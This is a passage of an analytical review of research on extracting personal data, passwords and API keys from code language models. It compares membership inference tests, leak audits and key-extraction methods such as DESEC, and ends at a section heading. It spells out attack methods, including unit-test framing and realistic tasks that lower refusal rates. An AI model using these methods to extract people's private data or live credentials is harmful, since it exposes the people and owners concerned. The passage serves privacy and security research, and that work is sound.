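Li, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Are AI Coders Snitches?*, tested nine methods on pretraining data. Their benchmark, CodeSnitch, contains 9,600 functions in Python, Java and C++. Half come from known training corpora, and half from code written after January 1, 2024, when all eight of the tested models already existed. The average results for Python were much weaker:

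| Test | AUC | Members found when 5% of non-members are wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| ReCaLL | 0.796 | 28% |
| Perplexity | 0.612 | 11% |
| AdvPrompt-MIA | 0.565 | 9% |
| CodeMI, which trains substitute models | 0.511 | 0% |

ReCaLL measures how the probability a model assigns to a function changes when the prompt first shows the model other code that it hasn't trained on. If 14.5% of candidates were in the training data, as in the CodeParrot test, about half of those ReCaLL flagged at this setting would be in the training data. That proportion is much higher than the CodexLeaks filter's, but ReCaLL would miss 72% of the candidates that were in the training data.

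Even ReCaLL's score may partly reflect the age of the code. ReCaLL first shows the model code that is as recent as the non-members, and Li, Wei and colleagues suspect that this helps it. When they repeated the tests with the same members but with non-members from 2026, the average AUC for perplexity rose from 0.578 to 0.738. The newer code was less familiar to the models, perhaps because it used newer programming libraries, and this raised the AUC even though the models remembered their training data no better than before.

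This complicates the use of later code as a control. The year of publication should have little effect on how predictable a birth date or random key is. But with whole functions, a test that appears to detect membership in the training data can actually be measuring the code's age.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Pretraining Code in LLMs*, argue that Gotcha's benchmark, which randomly divides one dataset into members and non-members, doesn't reflect the real differences between the two. They instead use members from a dataset released in 2021 and non-members from after January 2024. This age difference could account for some of their test's success. A random division avoids the problem because both groups are equally old.

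The test itself, SynPrune, is a sensible way to look for secrets because it ignores tokens that Python's grammar makes predictable, such as a closing bracket, and scores only the rest. It improved on earlier tests by 15.4% on average. In the billing file, a similar rule would ignore the quotation marks and score the password. But the password has only about six tokens, and short code is hard to classify. In the CodeSnitch tests on StarCoder2-7B, perplexity had an AUC of only 0.536 on functions of 100 to 200 tokens.

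Most of these tests also need token probabilities, which GPT-6 Astra and many other leading models don't return. Gotcha can work from the target's text alone, but it did well only when the target used beam search, which looks for the most probable completion overall. Commercial chat models normally pick tokens at random instead. When Yang and colleagues made the target do this, choosing from the most likely candidates, Gotcha's AUC dropped from 0.98 to 0.59.

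## How much personal information have tests extracted?

Researchers have confirmed about 9 to 18 leaks for every thousand outputs they requested from code models, counting only leaks that passed both the GitHub search and human review.

The figures come from three methods. Niu and colleagues ran CodexLeaks on Codex in 2023. Han, Deng and colleagues (2025) then automated prompt writing and output checking in *Codebreaker*. In 2026, Ge and colleagues audited five newer models with their own method and reran both older methods for comparison.

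| Method and target | Outputs requested | With 1 to 100 GitHub matches | Confirmed leaks | Leaks per thousand outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodexLeaks on Codex, 2023 | 2,560 | 124 | 43 | 16.8 |
| CodexLeaks, rerun in 2026 | 4,090 | 105 | 36 | 8.8 |
| Codebreaker, rerun in 2026 | 3,620 | 151 | 46 | 12.7 |
| 2026 audit, average GPT model | 6,000 | 302 | 105.7 | 17.6 |
| 2026 audit, average DeepSeek model | 6,000 | 195 | 79.5 | 13.3 |

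The 4,090 outputs for the CodexLeaks rerun are the sum of the published rows, because the printed total of 3,850 is 240 too low.

These rates aren't strictly comparable, because each Codex output was ten tokens of text, while each output in the 2026 audit was a whole software test that could contain several personal details. The researchers also designed all of the prompts to draw out private data, so the rates don't show how often programmers would see any in ordinary work.

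*Security Attacks on LLM-based Code Completion Tools* (2025) reports an attack on GitHub Copilot that obtained 54 real email addresses and 314 physical addresses associated with GitHub user names.

### The 43 leaks from Codex

Niu and colleagues wrote prompts for 19 types of personal information, from names and phone numbers to medical records and private keys. They wrote them in Python, the database language SQL and the data format JSON, because they expected to find personal data in all three. Some prompts were unfinished code, others were comments asking for code, and some used Chinese field names.

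They started with about 200 handwritten prompts, read more than 1,000 answers, and kept the styles that seemed to work. Some of the final prompts contain deliberate typos and broken syntax, on the theory that careless programmers are more likely to leave private data in their code.

A generic request for a password nearly always produced an empty or dummy value. When the prompt included specific details or the first characters of a password, the share of outputs that looked like leaks, but were not necessarily real ones, rose from 0.1% to 26%. Niu and colleagues therefore set a low temperature for specific prompts and a high one for generic prompts, since a real value would be among the model's less likely answers to a generic prompt.

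Codex answered each of the 512 prompts five times, giving 2,560 outputs. The membership inference filter kept 1,443 of them, and reviewers confirmed leaks in 1.7% of the original 2,560. Niu and colleagues also say that about 8% of the prompts led to a leak, which is true only if no prompt led to more than one. If the outputs were independent, a 95% confidence interval for the leak rate per output would run from about 1.2% to 2.3%, but it should be wider because five outputs share each prompt.

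Most of the leaks were identifiable data, and few were secrets:

| Class | Outputs | Confirmed leaks | Leaks per thousand outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiable | 1,170 | 33 | 28.2 |
| Private | 765 | 6 | 7.8 |
| Secret | 625 | 4 | 6.4 |

The published examples vary a lot in seriousness, which a count of 43 doesn't show. One is a record with a person's name, street address, phone number, email address and fax number. Codex's answers stopped after ten tokens, so a single answer could have supplied only part of this record. Another example gives a patient's sex, age, diagnosis and antibiotic treatment but no name. A third is just the web address of a profile picture.

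Niu and colleagues reported their findings to GitHub and OpenAI before publishing. GitHub acknowledged that users upload private content and pointed to its procedure for removing it, but didn't specifically address the model's leaks. OpenAI had not yet replied.

### Leaks about someone else

Suppose a test file in the bookseller's repository lists Mara Ellwood and her colleague Idris Penhale with their phone numbers. An attacker prompts the model for Mara's number. Niu and colleagues call the result a *targeted leak* if the model outputs her number and an *indirect leak* if it outputs Idris's.

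For a targeted leak, the researchers looked for evidence on GitHub that tied the subject of the prompt and the leaked data to the same source. For an indirect leak, the data had to be valid and belong to someone else. Of the 43 leaks, 13 were targeted and 30 were indirect. Birth dates, email addresses and phone numbers made up 26 of the indirect leaks.

Only about 5 outputs in a thousand would therefore have given an attacker data on the subject of the prompt. The success rate would have been more than three times as high for an attacker willing to accept data on anyone.

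Indirect leaks also make it harder for people to check their own exposure. Even if Idris prompts the model with his own name and gets nothing, his number could still appear when someone asks about Mara. He would have to test the names of everyone listed near him, and he may not know who they are.

Indirect leaks tended to come from the same file as the person in the prompt, which Niu and colleagues attribute to filters that block exact copies of training text. Such a filter might block Mara's name followed by her own number but allow her name followed by Idris's number, because no file contains that combination. However, they don't compare results with and without a filter.

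The published results also fit a simpler explanation. A model that has seen a long list of people in one format may memorize many of the phone numbers without reliably memorizing which name goes with which number.

### Codebreaker and automatic prompts

CodexLeaks depends on hand-written prompts and templates designed for Codex. According to Ge and colleagues, Codebreaker instead generates new prompts by mutation, in which software repeatedly alters existing ones. The number of prompts therefore no longer depends on how many a researcher has time to write.

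Codebreaker also automates the checking. Software uses named-entity recognition to pick out strings that look like names, addresses or other personal details. It then searches GitHub for each string and accepts any with at least one match, with no upper limit on the number of matches.

*Patch the Leak* (Guo, Ma and colleagues, 2025), which shares three authors with *Codebreaker*, summarises the results of running Codebreaker and CodexLeaks on several open and commercial code models. The models still leaked personal information, even though developers had used anonymization methods to remove it. The commercial models leaked about 20% less than the open ones. Guo and colleagues suspect that commercial developers do more alignment training, which teaches a model to behave as its developer intends and can include teaching it to decline requests for private data.

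When Ge and colleagues reran Codebreaker, reviewers confirmed 46 leaks, including 11 email addresses, 8 phone numbers, 5 names and 5 passwords. The original automated checks would have counted more than three times as many, so a total from the original version isn't comparable with the 43 leaks from Codex.

### Personal data in unit tests

In their audit, Ge and colleagues get personal data from a model indirectly, by asking it for unit tests. A unit test is a short piece of code that runs a function on sample input and checks the result. To test a function that registers a new customer for the bookseller, for example, the model has to supply a name, an address and an email address, and it may use a real person's.

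The audit has five stages:

1. A language model writes programming tasks that need a particular type of personal data in a realistic setting, such as a company's internal software, a mobile app or a game. It writes 20 tasks for each pairing of a setting with a type of data.
2. The model under test writes code for each task.
3. The same model writes ten unit tests for that code, with hints in the prompt about what realistic data looks like.
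4. Software collects the personal details from the sample inputs and ignores the rest of the answer.
5. A second language model discards implausible values, and the remaining ones go through the GitHub search and human review.

Asking for unit tests avoids many refusals, since developers often do it. Without this step, the refusal rate doubled to 70%. A leak could also happen by accident if a programmer asks for tests, gets a real person's details, mistakes them for sample data, and publishes them in a new repository. Ordinary requests are less likely to produce real details than the audit's prompts, which contained hints.

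Ge and colleagues tested 15 types of personal data with 6,000 tests per model. The average extraction rate was 17.6 per thousand (1.76%) for the GPT models and 13.3 per thousand (1.33%) for the DeepSeek models.

The results for each model show how much refusals affect the totals:

| Model | Tests answered | Confirmed leaks | Leaks per thousand answered tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 4,874 | 128 | 26.3 |
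| GPT-OSS | 4,294 | 123 | 28.6 |
| GPT-4o | 2,881 | 81 | 28.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 4,559 | 86 | 18.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4,511 | 75 | 16.6 |

GPT-4o leaked far less in total than GPT-4.1, mainly because it refused 52% of the tests, compared with 19% for GPT-4.1. It answered none of the tests about bank statements or credit cards. When GPT-4o did answer, it leaked about as often as the other two GPT models. Its refusals probably hid what it had memorized, so an attacker who found a way around them might get as much from it as from GPT-4.1.

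These totals don't quite match the published summary, which gives an average of 105.7 for the GPT models. The three totals average 110.7, and adding up the leaks by type of data gives an average of 100.3. The differences are too small to affect the comparison between models.

The audit doesn't reproduce the lower leak rate that Guo and colleagues report for commercial models. The two models with secret weights, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, averaged about 105 confirmed leaks, and the three with public weights averaged about 95. Five models are too few to settle whether commercial models leak less. The open models in the earlier experiments may also have had much less alignment training than GPT-OSS or DeepSeek-R1, in which case the two results wouldn't conflict.

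All five models date from 2025 or earlier, and developers have since released much stronger ones. Larger models tend to memorize more, but newer ones may refuse more requests or have cleaner training data, so it's hard to say whether the same audit would find more or fewer leaks today.

### Which details leak most often?

The types of data that leaked most differ from one test to another. The table gives confirmed leaks per thousand outputs, using the number of outputs that each study lists:

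| Type of data | CodexLeaks on Codex | Codebreaker rerun | GPT models, 2026 | DeepSeek models, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birth date | 76.9 | 12.9 | 50.0 | 22.5 |
| Email address | 40.9 | 25.5 | 25.5 | 39.2 |
| Phone number | 26.7 | 18.3 | 7.8 | 3.3 |
| Medical record | 25.8 | 5.3 | 10.0 | 5.0 |
| Postal address | 22.2 | 10.0 | 17.5 | 33.8 |
| Private or secret key | 20.0 | 11.9 | 20.0 | 15.0 |
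| Password | 8.9 | 15.4 | 15.9 | 7.5 |
| Name | 0 | 27.8 | 21.8 | 25.0 |
| User name | 0 | 12.3 | 34.6 | 9.4 |

Email addresses are the only type among the top three in every column. They are fairly strong evidence of memorization, since an invented address rarely matches a real one. On average, 24.5 email addresses per DeepSeek model had 1 to 100 matches, and the reviewers confirmed 23.5 of them. They confirmed 35 addresses from DeepSeek-V3, about two-fifths of its leaks.

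Birth dates rank first for both Codex and the GPT models, but they are the weakest evidence of leakage because a date that a model makes up will often match someone's real one. The other tests don't support their high rank well either. When Ge and colleagues reran CodexLeaks, birth dates leaked at 14.3 per thousand, less than a fifth of the rate for Codex. Among the GPT models, GPT-OSS produced 18 of the 29 confirmed birth dates and GPT-4.1 produced only 3.

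The rate of 50 per thousand for the GPT models may also be wrong. Ge and colleagues list 200 birth-date tests per model but report that every model answered more than 200, from 217 for GPT-4o to 374 for DeepSeek-V3. If there were 400 tests, the rate for the GPT models would be 25 per thousand, just below the rate for email addresses and well below that for user names.

The rates for email addresses may be too low because they may count tests that were never run. The study lists 600 email tests per model, yet four of the five models answered exactly 200 and GPT-4o answered 195. There were probably only 200 tests, though the models may instead have refused every test in two of the three settings. With 200 tests, the rates would be about 77 per thousand for the GPT models and 118 for the DeepSeek models, and email addresses would rank first in both families.

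Leaving out birth dates would lower the overall rate in the older Codex result from 16.8 to 11.8 per thousand, but would hardly change the newer results for the GPT models. So even if every confirmed birth date were a coincidence, most of the leaks in the 2026 audit would remain.

User names account for about 28 of the 106 leaks in an average GPT model, and names for another 9. Either may reveal little by itself. Email and postal addresses, which together make up nearly half the total for the DeepSeek models, are more worrying because a stranger could use either to contact or find the person.

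The leak rates for less common types of data are based on very few cases. The rate for private keys on Codex comes from one leak in 50 outputs. Even if those outputs were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be about 0.5 to 107 per thousand. The four medical records from Codex are similarly weak evidence that medical data leaks more often than, for example, postal addresses.

### Does the newer audit find 2.56 times as many leaks?

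Ge and colleagues report that their audit detected 2.56 times as much leakage as existing methods. This appears to be a ratio of raw counts. The GPT and DeepSeek results average 92.6 leaks, and the CodexLeaks rerun found 36, so rounding 92.6 down to 92 gives 2.56. But the audit used 6,000 tests per model, while the rerun had 4,090 outputs, so the audit would have found more leaks even at the same rate.

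Their comparison of leak rates, which adjusts for the number of outputs, shows a much smaller gain:

| Class | 2026 audit | Codebreaker rerun | CodexLeaks rerun | Gain over Codebreaker | Gain over CodexLeaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiable | 22.55 | 19.75 | 16.05 | 1.14 times | 1.41 times |
| Private | 3.90 | 3.70 | 2.27 | 1.05 times | 1.72 times |
| Secret | 13.64 | 10.43 | 6.09 | 1.31 times | 2.24 times |

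The first three columns of figures show the number of outputs per thousand with at least one confirmed leak. The gain over Codebreaker, the stronger of the two older methods, is between 5% and 31%. For private data, the gain is too small to mean much, since the Codebreaker rerun confirmed only three leaks in that class.

The newer audit probably works better than CodexLeaks on current models, because the CodexLeaks prompts were meant for a model that just continued whatever text it received. Some of the newer audit's leaks may also be copied from the hints in its prompts.

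The improvement is clearer for outputs that reveal several details about the same person. Ge and colleagues measure this with *interconnected leakage*, a metric from Han and colleagues. For identifiable data, 4.75 in every thousand tests, or about ten tests per model, contained at least two connected details, compared with 2.11 per thousand for Codebreaker and 1.78 for CodexLeaks.

A name and the matching street address can do more harm together than either would alone. The method partly explains the higher rate, because a unit test often needs a whole record as input, which gives the model several chances to output related details. Codebreaker had the higher rates of interconnected leakage for private and secret data, but each rate corresponds to less than one output per run.

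## Can passwords and API keys be extracted?

Code models can reproduce real API keys, the strings that programs send to online services to identify the customer. It is much less clear whether an outsider can get a commercial model to output a key that still works.

Software usually generates API keys at random, so a model can't infer one from context the way it might infer the name "Mara" from an email address. Many keys also have a fixed format. An Amazon access key identifier, for example, is four fixed characters followed by 16 capital letters or digits, so one short search pattern can find such keys in millions of files.

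A leaked key does harm only until its owner cancels it. Until then, it may let a stranger read the owner's data, send messages in the owner's name or run up bills, according to *Your Code Secret Belongs to Me* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024). Some services require two credentials, so one alone may not be enough to gain access.

An attacker can also check a key by trying it, which isn't possible with a birth date. Passwords are harder to use because the attacker also has to know which account and server they belong to, though the billing file happens to contain both.

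### Well-formed, real and working keys

Studies of credentials count different things, and their totals can differ by a factor of a hundred or more depending on which they use.

| Term | Test | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Well-formed | The string fits the provider's format and isn't an obvious dummy | A key the model made up |
| Real | The string occurs in training data or, as a substitute, in public code | The bookseller's old key, cancelled last year |
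| Working | The service accepts it today | The bookseller's current key |

Huang and colleagues call a well-formed string "plausible". Even a real key, in the sense used here, may be a sample from a manual.

### Filling gaps in 900 files

Huang and colleagues removed credentials from real code and had code models fill the gaps:

1. They chose 18 types of credential from cloud, messaging, payment and software services, and worked out the format of each.
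2. They searched GitHub for files containing these credentials and picked 50 files per type, or 900 in all.
3. They deleted the credential and the rest of its line, along with any other credentials they detected in the file.
4. They asked each tool to complete the gap, using the code on both sides.
5. They filtered the answers and searched GitHub for the ones that passed.

The filters rejected strings with the wrong format, unusually little randomness, obvious patterns such as four identical characters in a row, or ordinary words such as "EXAMPLE". For the editor tools, the researchers put each file in its own project so the tools couldn't copy keys from other open files.

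They tested GitHub Copilot and Amazon's CodeWhisperer in July 2023, and four other models in early 2024:

| Tool | Suggestions | Well-formed | Found on GitHub | The removed original | A different key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 8,127 | 2,702 | 200 | 103 | 97 |
| CodeWhisperer | 736 | 129 | 18 | 11 | 7 |
| Code Llama | 194 | 100 | 24 | 11 | 13 |
| Stable Code | 70 | 52 | 11 | 2 | 9 |
| Gemini | 551 | 445 | 8 | 3 | 5 |
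| ChatGPT | 353 | 96 | 4 | 3 | 1 |

Copilot's totals are larger partly because it gave up to ten suggestions per gap, while CodeWhisperer gave one. For both tools, about 2.5% of suggestions matched a string on GitHub. If the 103 original keys Copilot reproduced each came from a different file, it restored the missing key in about 11% of the files.

A well-formed key is weak evidence of extraction. Four-fifths of Gemini's suggestions were well-formed, but only 2% of those had a public match. The researchers had told both chatbots how the key began and how long it was, so either could easily make up a string that fit.

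The rate of well-formed keys also varied by type. Copilot's first suggestion was well-formed for 90% of the test keys from the payment company Midtrans, but for only 2% of the Amazon identifiers.

These counts could be too low because GitHub's search covers only the current main branch of each repository, and because some of the 900 files may have been too new to be in the tools' training data.

### How many of the keys worked?

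For ethical reasons, Huang and colleagues tried using only three types of key. Payment companies issue these for a sandbox, a test environment where no real money moves.

Judging by the published rates, Copilot alone suggested around 800 well-formed strings of these three types. Only two distinct keys from all six tools worked, and both were sample keys from the documentation of the payment company Stripe. Huang and colleagues therefore found no working private key and concluded that they had nobody to warn.

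The researchers didn't try the other 15 types, so that result may not hold for them. Live keys may be less likely to work than sandbox keys, because owners have more reason to cancel them after a leak, but a live key that does work is far more dangerous.

The 18 types also differ greatly in value. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that one of them, a Google client identifier, is considered safe to publish by itself. They label another as a live secret key from the payment company Flutterwave, but the listed format begins with `FLWPUBK_TEST`, which suggests a public test key.

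### Strong and weak memorization

Huang and colleagues call a credential returned by the model *strongly memorized* if it is the one they had removed from that file, and *weakly memorized* if it is a different string that also occurs on GitHub.

Suppose an attacker sends the model the cleaned-up billing file. The memorization is strong if the model returns the bookseller's password, and weak if it returns the password of a florist whose settings file looks similar. This is similar to the difference between targeted and indirect leaks of personal details.

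The terms are slightly misleading because a model may have memorized a "weakly memorized" key well. Five of the six tools produced one of the Stripe sample keys and four produced the other, yet both keys count as weakly memorized. A model may produce a string in the wrong files because the string appeared so often in its training data.

The weak group probably contains more harmless strings than the strong group for the same reason. A sample key copied from a manual into thousands of projects can appear in the output for almost any prompt, and the word filter misses it unless it contains a word such as "EXAMPLE". Huang and colleagues don't report how many of the 97 weak matches from Copilot were samples.

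Files that led to strong memorization tended to be longer than the others. The evidence is fairly thin, because Huang and colleagues used a significance level of 0.10 and compared six measures of length across several groups.

### How real keys differ from invented ones

An attacker who can see token probabilities has better evidence than the key's format. In *Decoding Secret Memorization in Code LLMs Through Token-Level Characterization*, Nie, Xu and colleagues (2024) had the open model StarCoder2-15B complete keys in 2,400 files. Each prompt contained the key's fixed opening characters and up to seven lines from before the line with the key.

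Nie and colleagues counted a key as real if the service accepted it, or if they found it on GitHub and it wasn't merely a usage example. They then compared 311 real keys with 311 invented ones and found four differences:

- **Probabilities that rise and stay high.** The first few tokens of a real key often had low probabilities, but by the tenth token, all 100 real Google keys were above 0.9.
- **Higher probabilities overall.** The tokens of invented keys were scattered between 0 and 1.
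- **A clear favourite at each step.** In real keys, the chosen token was usually much more probable than the runner-up.
- **Less repetition.** Some invented keys fell into loops, which lowered their entropy, a measure of how varied the characters are.

Real keys also tended to consist of longer tokens, while invented ones often came out one character at a time.

The first difference matches the earlier example of the bookseller's password, in which only the first token was improbable. This difference is why taking the most probable token often fails.

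Nie and colleagues used these differences in an extraction method called DESEC. It scores each possible next token by how likely it is to belong to a real key, and combines that score with the model's probability for the token. It also rules out characters that the key's format doesn't allow, and keeps more alternatives during the first four steps.

DESEC recovered 1,076 real keys from five open models, each tested on 1,200 new prompts. Plain beam search, following five sequences at once, recovered 845. Without the token scores, DESEC recovered 907. The scores were useful only together with the format restriction. Without that restriction, DESEC recovered 514.

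Huang and colleagues' method recovered 230 keys from the same models. About 40% of DESEC's well-formed keys were real, compared with 7% in the earlier Copilot test, though the two tests involved different models and types of key.

The total of 1,076 adds up results from five models trained on overlapping public code, so a widely copied key could be counted five times. Stripe test keys were the largest group in that total, and the check on usage examples applied only to strings found through GitHub. A documentation key that the service accepted, like the two that Huang and colleagues found, would have counted as real.

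DESEC did much worse on eight other types of credential. From 4,000 prompts it produced 1,139 well-formed keys, of which 81 were real. The real ones were 47 live Stripe keys, 23 Google client secrets and 11 Amazon identifiers, with no GitHub access tokens. Amazon identifiers were the most common of the eight types on GitHub, but the models had probably memorized mainly the example from Amazon's documentation.

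Token probabilities show whether a model has memorized a string, but not whether the string is secret. On DeepSeek-Coder, DESEC's scoring model was right about only 47% of the tokens it labelled as part of real keys. Nie and colleagues attribute the errors to a sample key from the cloud provider Tencent that DeepSeek-Coder had memorized.

An attacker with only input-output access can't use DESEC on a commercial model, because the method has to change how the model chooses each token. If the interface returns log probabilities, the attacker could still use the same differences to rank finished answers.

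### A local model in place of the missing probabilities

Zhao and colleagues try to get around this restriction by training a model that the attacker controls. In outline, their method works like this:

1. The attacker queries the target with many variations of the standard code for calling a service.
2. Software keeps the answers that fit the provider's key format.
3. The attacker trains a local model on those answers, so that it imitates the target.
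4. The local model generates many more candidates, using its own token probabilities.
5. Filters discard candidates with repetitive stretches.

The local model had never seen the keys in its earlier training, so it could learn about them only from the target's answers. The local model can help recover a key when those answers each contain a different part of the key or an almost correct version of it, but not when the target has revealed nothing about the key.

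Zhao and colleagues tested the method on 500 keys, 100 from each of five providers. They fine-tuned three open models on code containing the keys, then treated these models as targets that return only text. The table gives the number of keys recovered out of 100, first by taking the target's most likely answer and then with StarCoder2-7B as the local model:

| Provider | DeepSeek-Coder-7B | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | LLaMA-3-8B |
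|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 50 → 57 | 37 → 45 | 48 → 54 |
| Google | 55 → 62 | 51 → 56 | 59 → 65 |
| OpenAI | 4 → 6 | 10 → 13 | 14 → 17 |
| OpenRouter | 28 → 45 | 36 → 39 | 44 → 51 |
| Stripe | 3 → 5 | 16 → 20 | 56 → 60 |
| Average | 28.0 → 35.0 | 30.0 → 34.6 | 44.2 → 49.4 |

These are averages over several ways and degrees of altering the code in the prompt. The local model helped in every case, but direct queries alone found at least 80% of the average total. For DeepSeek-Coder, about half of the improvement came from OpenRouter keys.

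The type of key mattered much more than the method. DeepSeek-Coder reproduced more than half of the Google keys but almost none of the OpenAI or Stripe keys. Key length can explain at most part of this difference. A model has more chances to get a character wrong in a long key, but LLaMA-3-8B reproduced 56 of the same Stripe keys. *Understanding Privacy Risks in Code Models Through Training Dynamics* (Yang, Velasco et al., 2025) also found that leakage risk in fine-tuned code models depends on the type of data.

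The filters for repetition helped only modestly. In one set of tests on DeepSeek-Coder, they raised the share of real keys among the candidates from 6.2% to 6.9% without losing any of the 170 real keys. They discarded only about a tenth of the invented keys, so roughly 14 remained for every real one. An attacker could still try all the remaining candidates, though the service might notice the failed attempts.

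### Fine-tuning on the keys makes memorization likelier

The main weakness of this experiment is that Zhao and colleagues trained the target models on the keys they then looked for. Each key was in a training set of 100 examples, whereas a file in a pretraining corpus may be one of hundreds of millions.

Wei and colleagues found weaker memorization in the larger of their two corpora, and they note that memorization develops differently in fine-tuning than in pretraining. The recovery rates of 28% to 49% therefore can't be used as estimates for keys that appeared once in a commercial model's pretraining data. They are more relevant to a company that fine-tunes a model on its own small collection of code, including its settings files.

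Other fine-tuning experiments also had high extraction rates. *Leaking LoRa* (2025) added 200 passwords to a model through fine-tuning and recovered 37 with a simple prompt. *PrivCode* (2025) planted five kinds of personal data, including passwords and user names, in fine-tuning examples. When the examples were repeated 10 or 100 times, CodeQwen1.5-7B leaked all five.

Models can also memorize random strings during pretraining, as GPT-2 did with the 87-character string. *Studying Memorization Dynamics in Large Language Models Across Pre-Training* follows the open model OLMo-2 13B through its training and reports more memorization of repeated data and of recently seen data, as Wei and colleagues also found.

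DESEC provides better evidence about pretraining than the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, because Nie and colleagues didn't train the five target models on the keys. But their method needs token probabilities. The Copilot test has neither problem, but it is more than three years old.

### Six keys from deployed models

Zhao and colleagues also tried their method on three deployed models and published six partly masked keys as examples:

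| Model | Keys shown |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-27B | Two for DeepSeek, one for Google |
| GPT-Codex 5.3 | One for DeepSeek |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Two for DeepSeek |

Every full key had a public match on GitHub. Because the keys are long random strings, the matches are good evidence that the models didn't make them up.

However, five of the six keys are for one provider's service, and the matches don't show whether any of the keys were private. Each could have been a sample, a cancelled key, or one that still worked. Zhao and colleagues didn't try the keys, again for ethical reasons. The providers could find out by checking their own records, without anyone using the keys.

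### Passwords are harder to confirm

The tests by Huang, Nie, Zhao and their colleagues cover credentials with fixed formats. Broader audits of personal data confirmed some passwords. However, passwords have no standard format to check, and a public match is weaker evidence for a password than for a provider's random key.

One reason is that models tend to invent the same passwords repeatedly. *Vibe Password Generation*, published in February 2026 by the AI security company Irregular, describes 50 separate requests to Claude Opus 4.6 for a password. The model gave the same 16-character string 18 times. A random password of that length would have about 98 bits of entropy, but Irregular estimates that Claude's had about 27. That reduces the guesses needed from about 10²⁹ to about 130 million.

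People and coding agents put these passwords into programs, which end up on GitHub. Irregular searched GitHub for password fragments typical of certain models and found dozens of results. An auditor who finds a password that a model produced in public code may therefore have found published model output rather than a leak.

GitGuardian tried to measure how common passwords written by models are. It collected 200 passwords from each of 40 models and used them to train software that recognises their typical character sequences. Of 34 million passwords that appeared on GitHub between November 2025 and March 2026, the software classified 28,000, or about 0.08%, as written by a model. GitGuardian concludes that the problem is not widespread.

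However, more than 0.08% of an audit's matches could be false, because an audit searches for strings that a model has just produced. These are far more likely to match passwords written by models than passwords chosen by people or random generators. The problem also varies between models. Only 35% of Claude Opus 4.6's passwords in GitGuardian's sample were distinct, while the GPT-5 models never repeated one.

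An auditor can reduce the uncertainty by checking the date of the matching file. If `vK7quarry19Tmz4` appeared in a settings file from 2019, before code models were in common use, the bookseller could be fairly sure that a person or an ordinary password generator had created it. A match in a file from 2026 would be much weaker evidence.

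## How much does knowing some of the code help?

A model memorizes a string together with the text that came before it, so an attacker who has that text should do better than one who has to make it up. The test on Codex shows no sign of this. Niu and colleagues counted their confirmed leaks by the source of the prompt:

| Source of the prompt | Prompts | Outputs | Confirmed leaks | Leak rate | Leaks about the person in the prompt |
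|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real GitHub files | 62 | 310 | 5 | 1.6% | 1 |
| Templates | 370 | 1,850 | 34 | 1.8% | 9 |
| Written by hand | 80 | 400 | 4 | 1.0% | 3 |

Prompts from real files leaked no more often than templates that anyone could fill in. Niu and colleagues point out that the templates even did slightly better, but these numbers are far too small to rank the two. If *p* is the leak rate for both kinds of prompt together (39 in 2,160), the standard error of the difference is

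√(*p*(1 − *p*)(1/310 + 1/1,850)) ≈ 0.8 percentage points,

while the observed difference is 0.2 points. Even if all the outputs were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the GitHub prompts would run from about 0.5% to 3.7%. Real code could be twice as effective as a template or less than a third as effective. For an 80% chance of detecting a doubling, the test would have needed about 1,100 outputs from GitHub prompts.

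The types of data requested don't explain the result either. More than a quarter of the GitHub prompts were for a password, PIN or token, which Codex rarely leaked. But if Codex had leaked data for each GitHub prompt at the average rate for that type of data, there would have been about six leaks instead of five.

The comparison also favored the templates, because Niu and colleagues had refined them on Codex and filled some of the slots with names that Codex had produced earlier. Nobody outside OpenAI could check whether Codex had trained on the GitHub files. The result is therefore weak evidence that training code doesn't help, but better evidence that an attacker can get some leaks without it.

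### Only the type of data

An attacker can extract personal data from some models without specifying what kind they want. Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Memorization in Code Models*, gave CodeParrot only the marker that begins every text. In 20,000 outputs, they found 40,125 different passages of at least six lines that matched its training data exactly. The outputs also contained 914 email addresses, 25 IP addresses and 25 keys that occurred in the training data.

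No human reviewed these 914 addresses, so they aren't comparable with the confirmed leaks from commercial models. Many may come from copyright notices, where programmers give their addresses on purpose. Of 381 memorized passages the researchers read, 216 contained licence or copyright text.

An attacker working this way can't target the bookseller, but even unrelated code gives some control over what the model outputs. When Yang and colleagues prompted the model with the opening lines of functions it hadn't trained on, the number of passages containing method calls rose from 25 to 60 out of 381, and the number dealing with errors rose from 9 to 32.

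Naming the type of data doesn't help much, since Codex nearly always returned an empty or dummy value for a generic password request.

### A realistic setting

Ge and colleagues tested how much a realistic setting helps by rerunning their audit without its realistic programming tasks, its library of hints or its requests for unit tests. The full version found an average of 99 leaks, and they counted how many of these each reduced version found again.

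| Version | Requests refused | Reference leaks found again | Other leaks | Leaks per answered request (full version = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 35% | 99 | – | 1.00 |
| No library | 58% | 57.2 (57.7%) | 5.3 | 0.98 |
| No realistic tasks | 24% | 43.6 (44.1%) | 2.4 | 0.40 |
| No library or realistic tasks | 42% | 33.6 (33.9%) | 5.2 | 0.44 |
| No unit tests | 70% | 22.8 (23.0%) | 1.3 | 0.53 |

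The last column can be calculated from the others if every version sent the same number of requests. Without the library, the audit lost more than 40% of the reference leaks, but refusals account for almost all of that loss. When the models did answer, they leaked about as often as they did with the library, so the library seems to matter mainly because it gets the models to respond.

Without the realistic tasks, the models refused fewer requests, but each answer was less than half as likely to contain a confirmed leak. Asking a model to "write a function that registers customers of an online bookshop" apparently brings out more real data than asking it to "write a function that takes an address".

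These figures may exaggerate the losses. Model outputs vary between runs, so even an unchanged audit would probably have missed some of the 99, and Ge and colleagues don't report a second run of the full audit that would show how many. The set of leaks does look fairly stable, though, since only about one in twelve of the leaks found without the library was new.

An attacker can write a believable task without having seen any of the target's code. Any programmer knows, for example, that a bookshop's software stores customers' addresses, and can describe such software. The library requires more, because it includes values from leaks confirmed in earlier runs. None of the versions used an actual file, so neither component tests what an attacker would gain from having one.

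### Code that is nearly right

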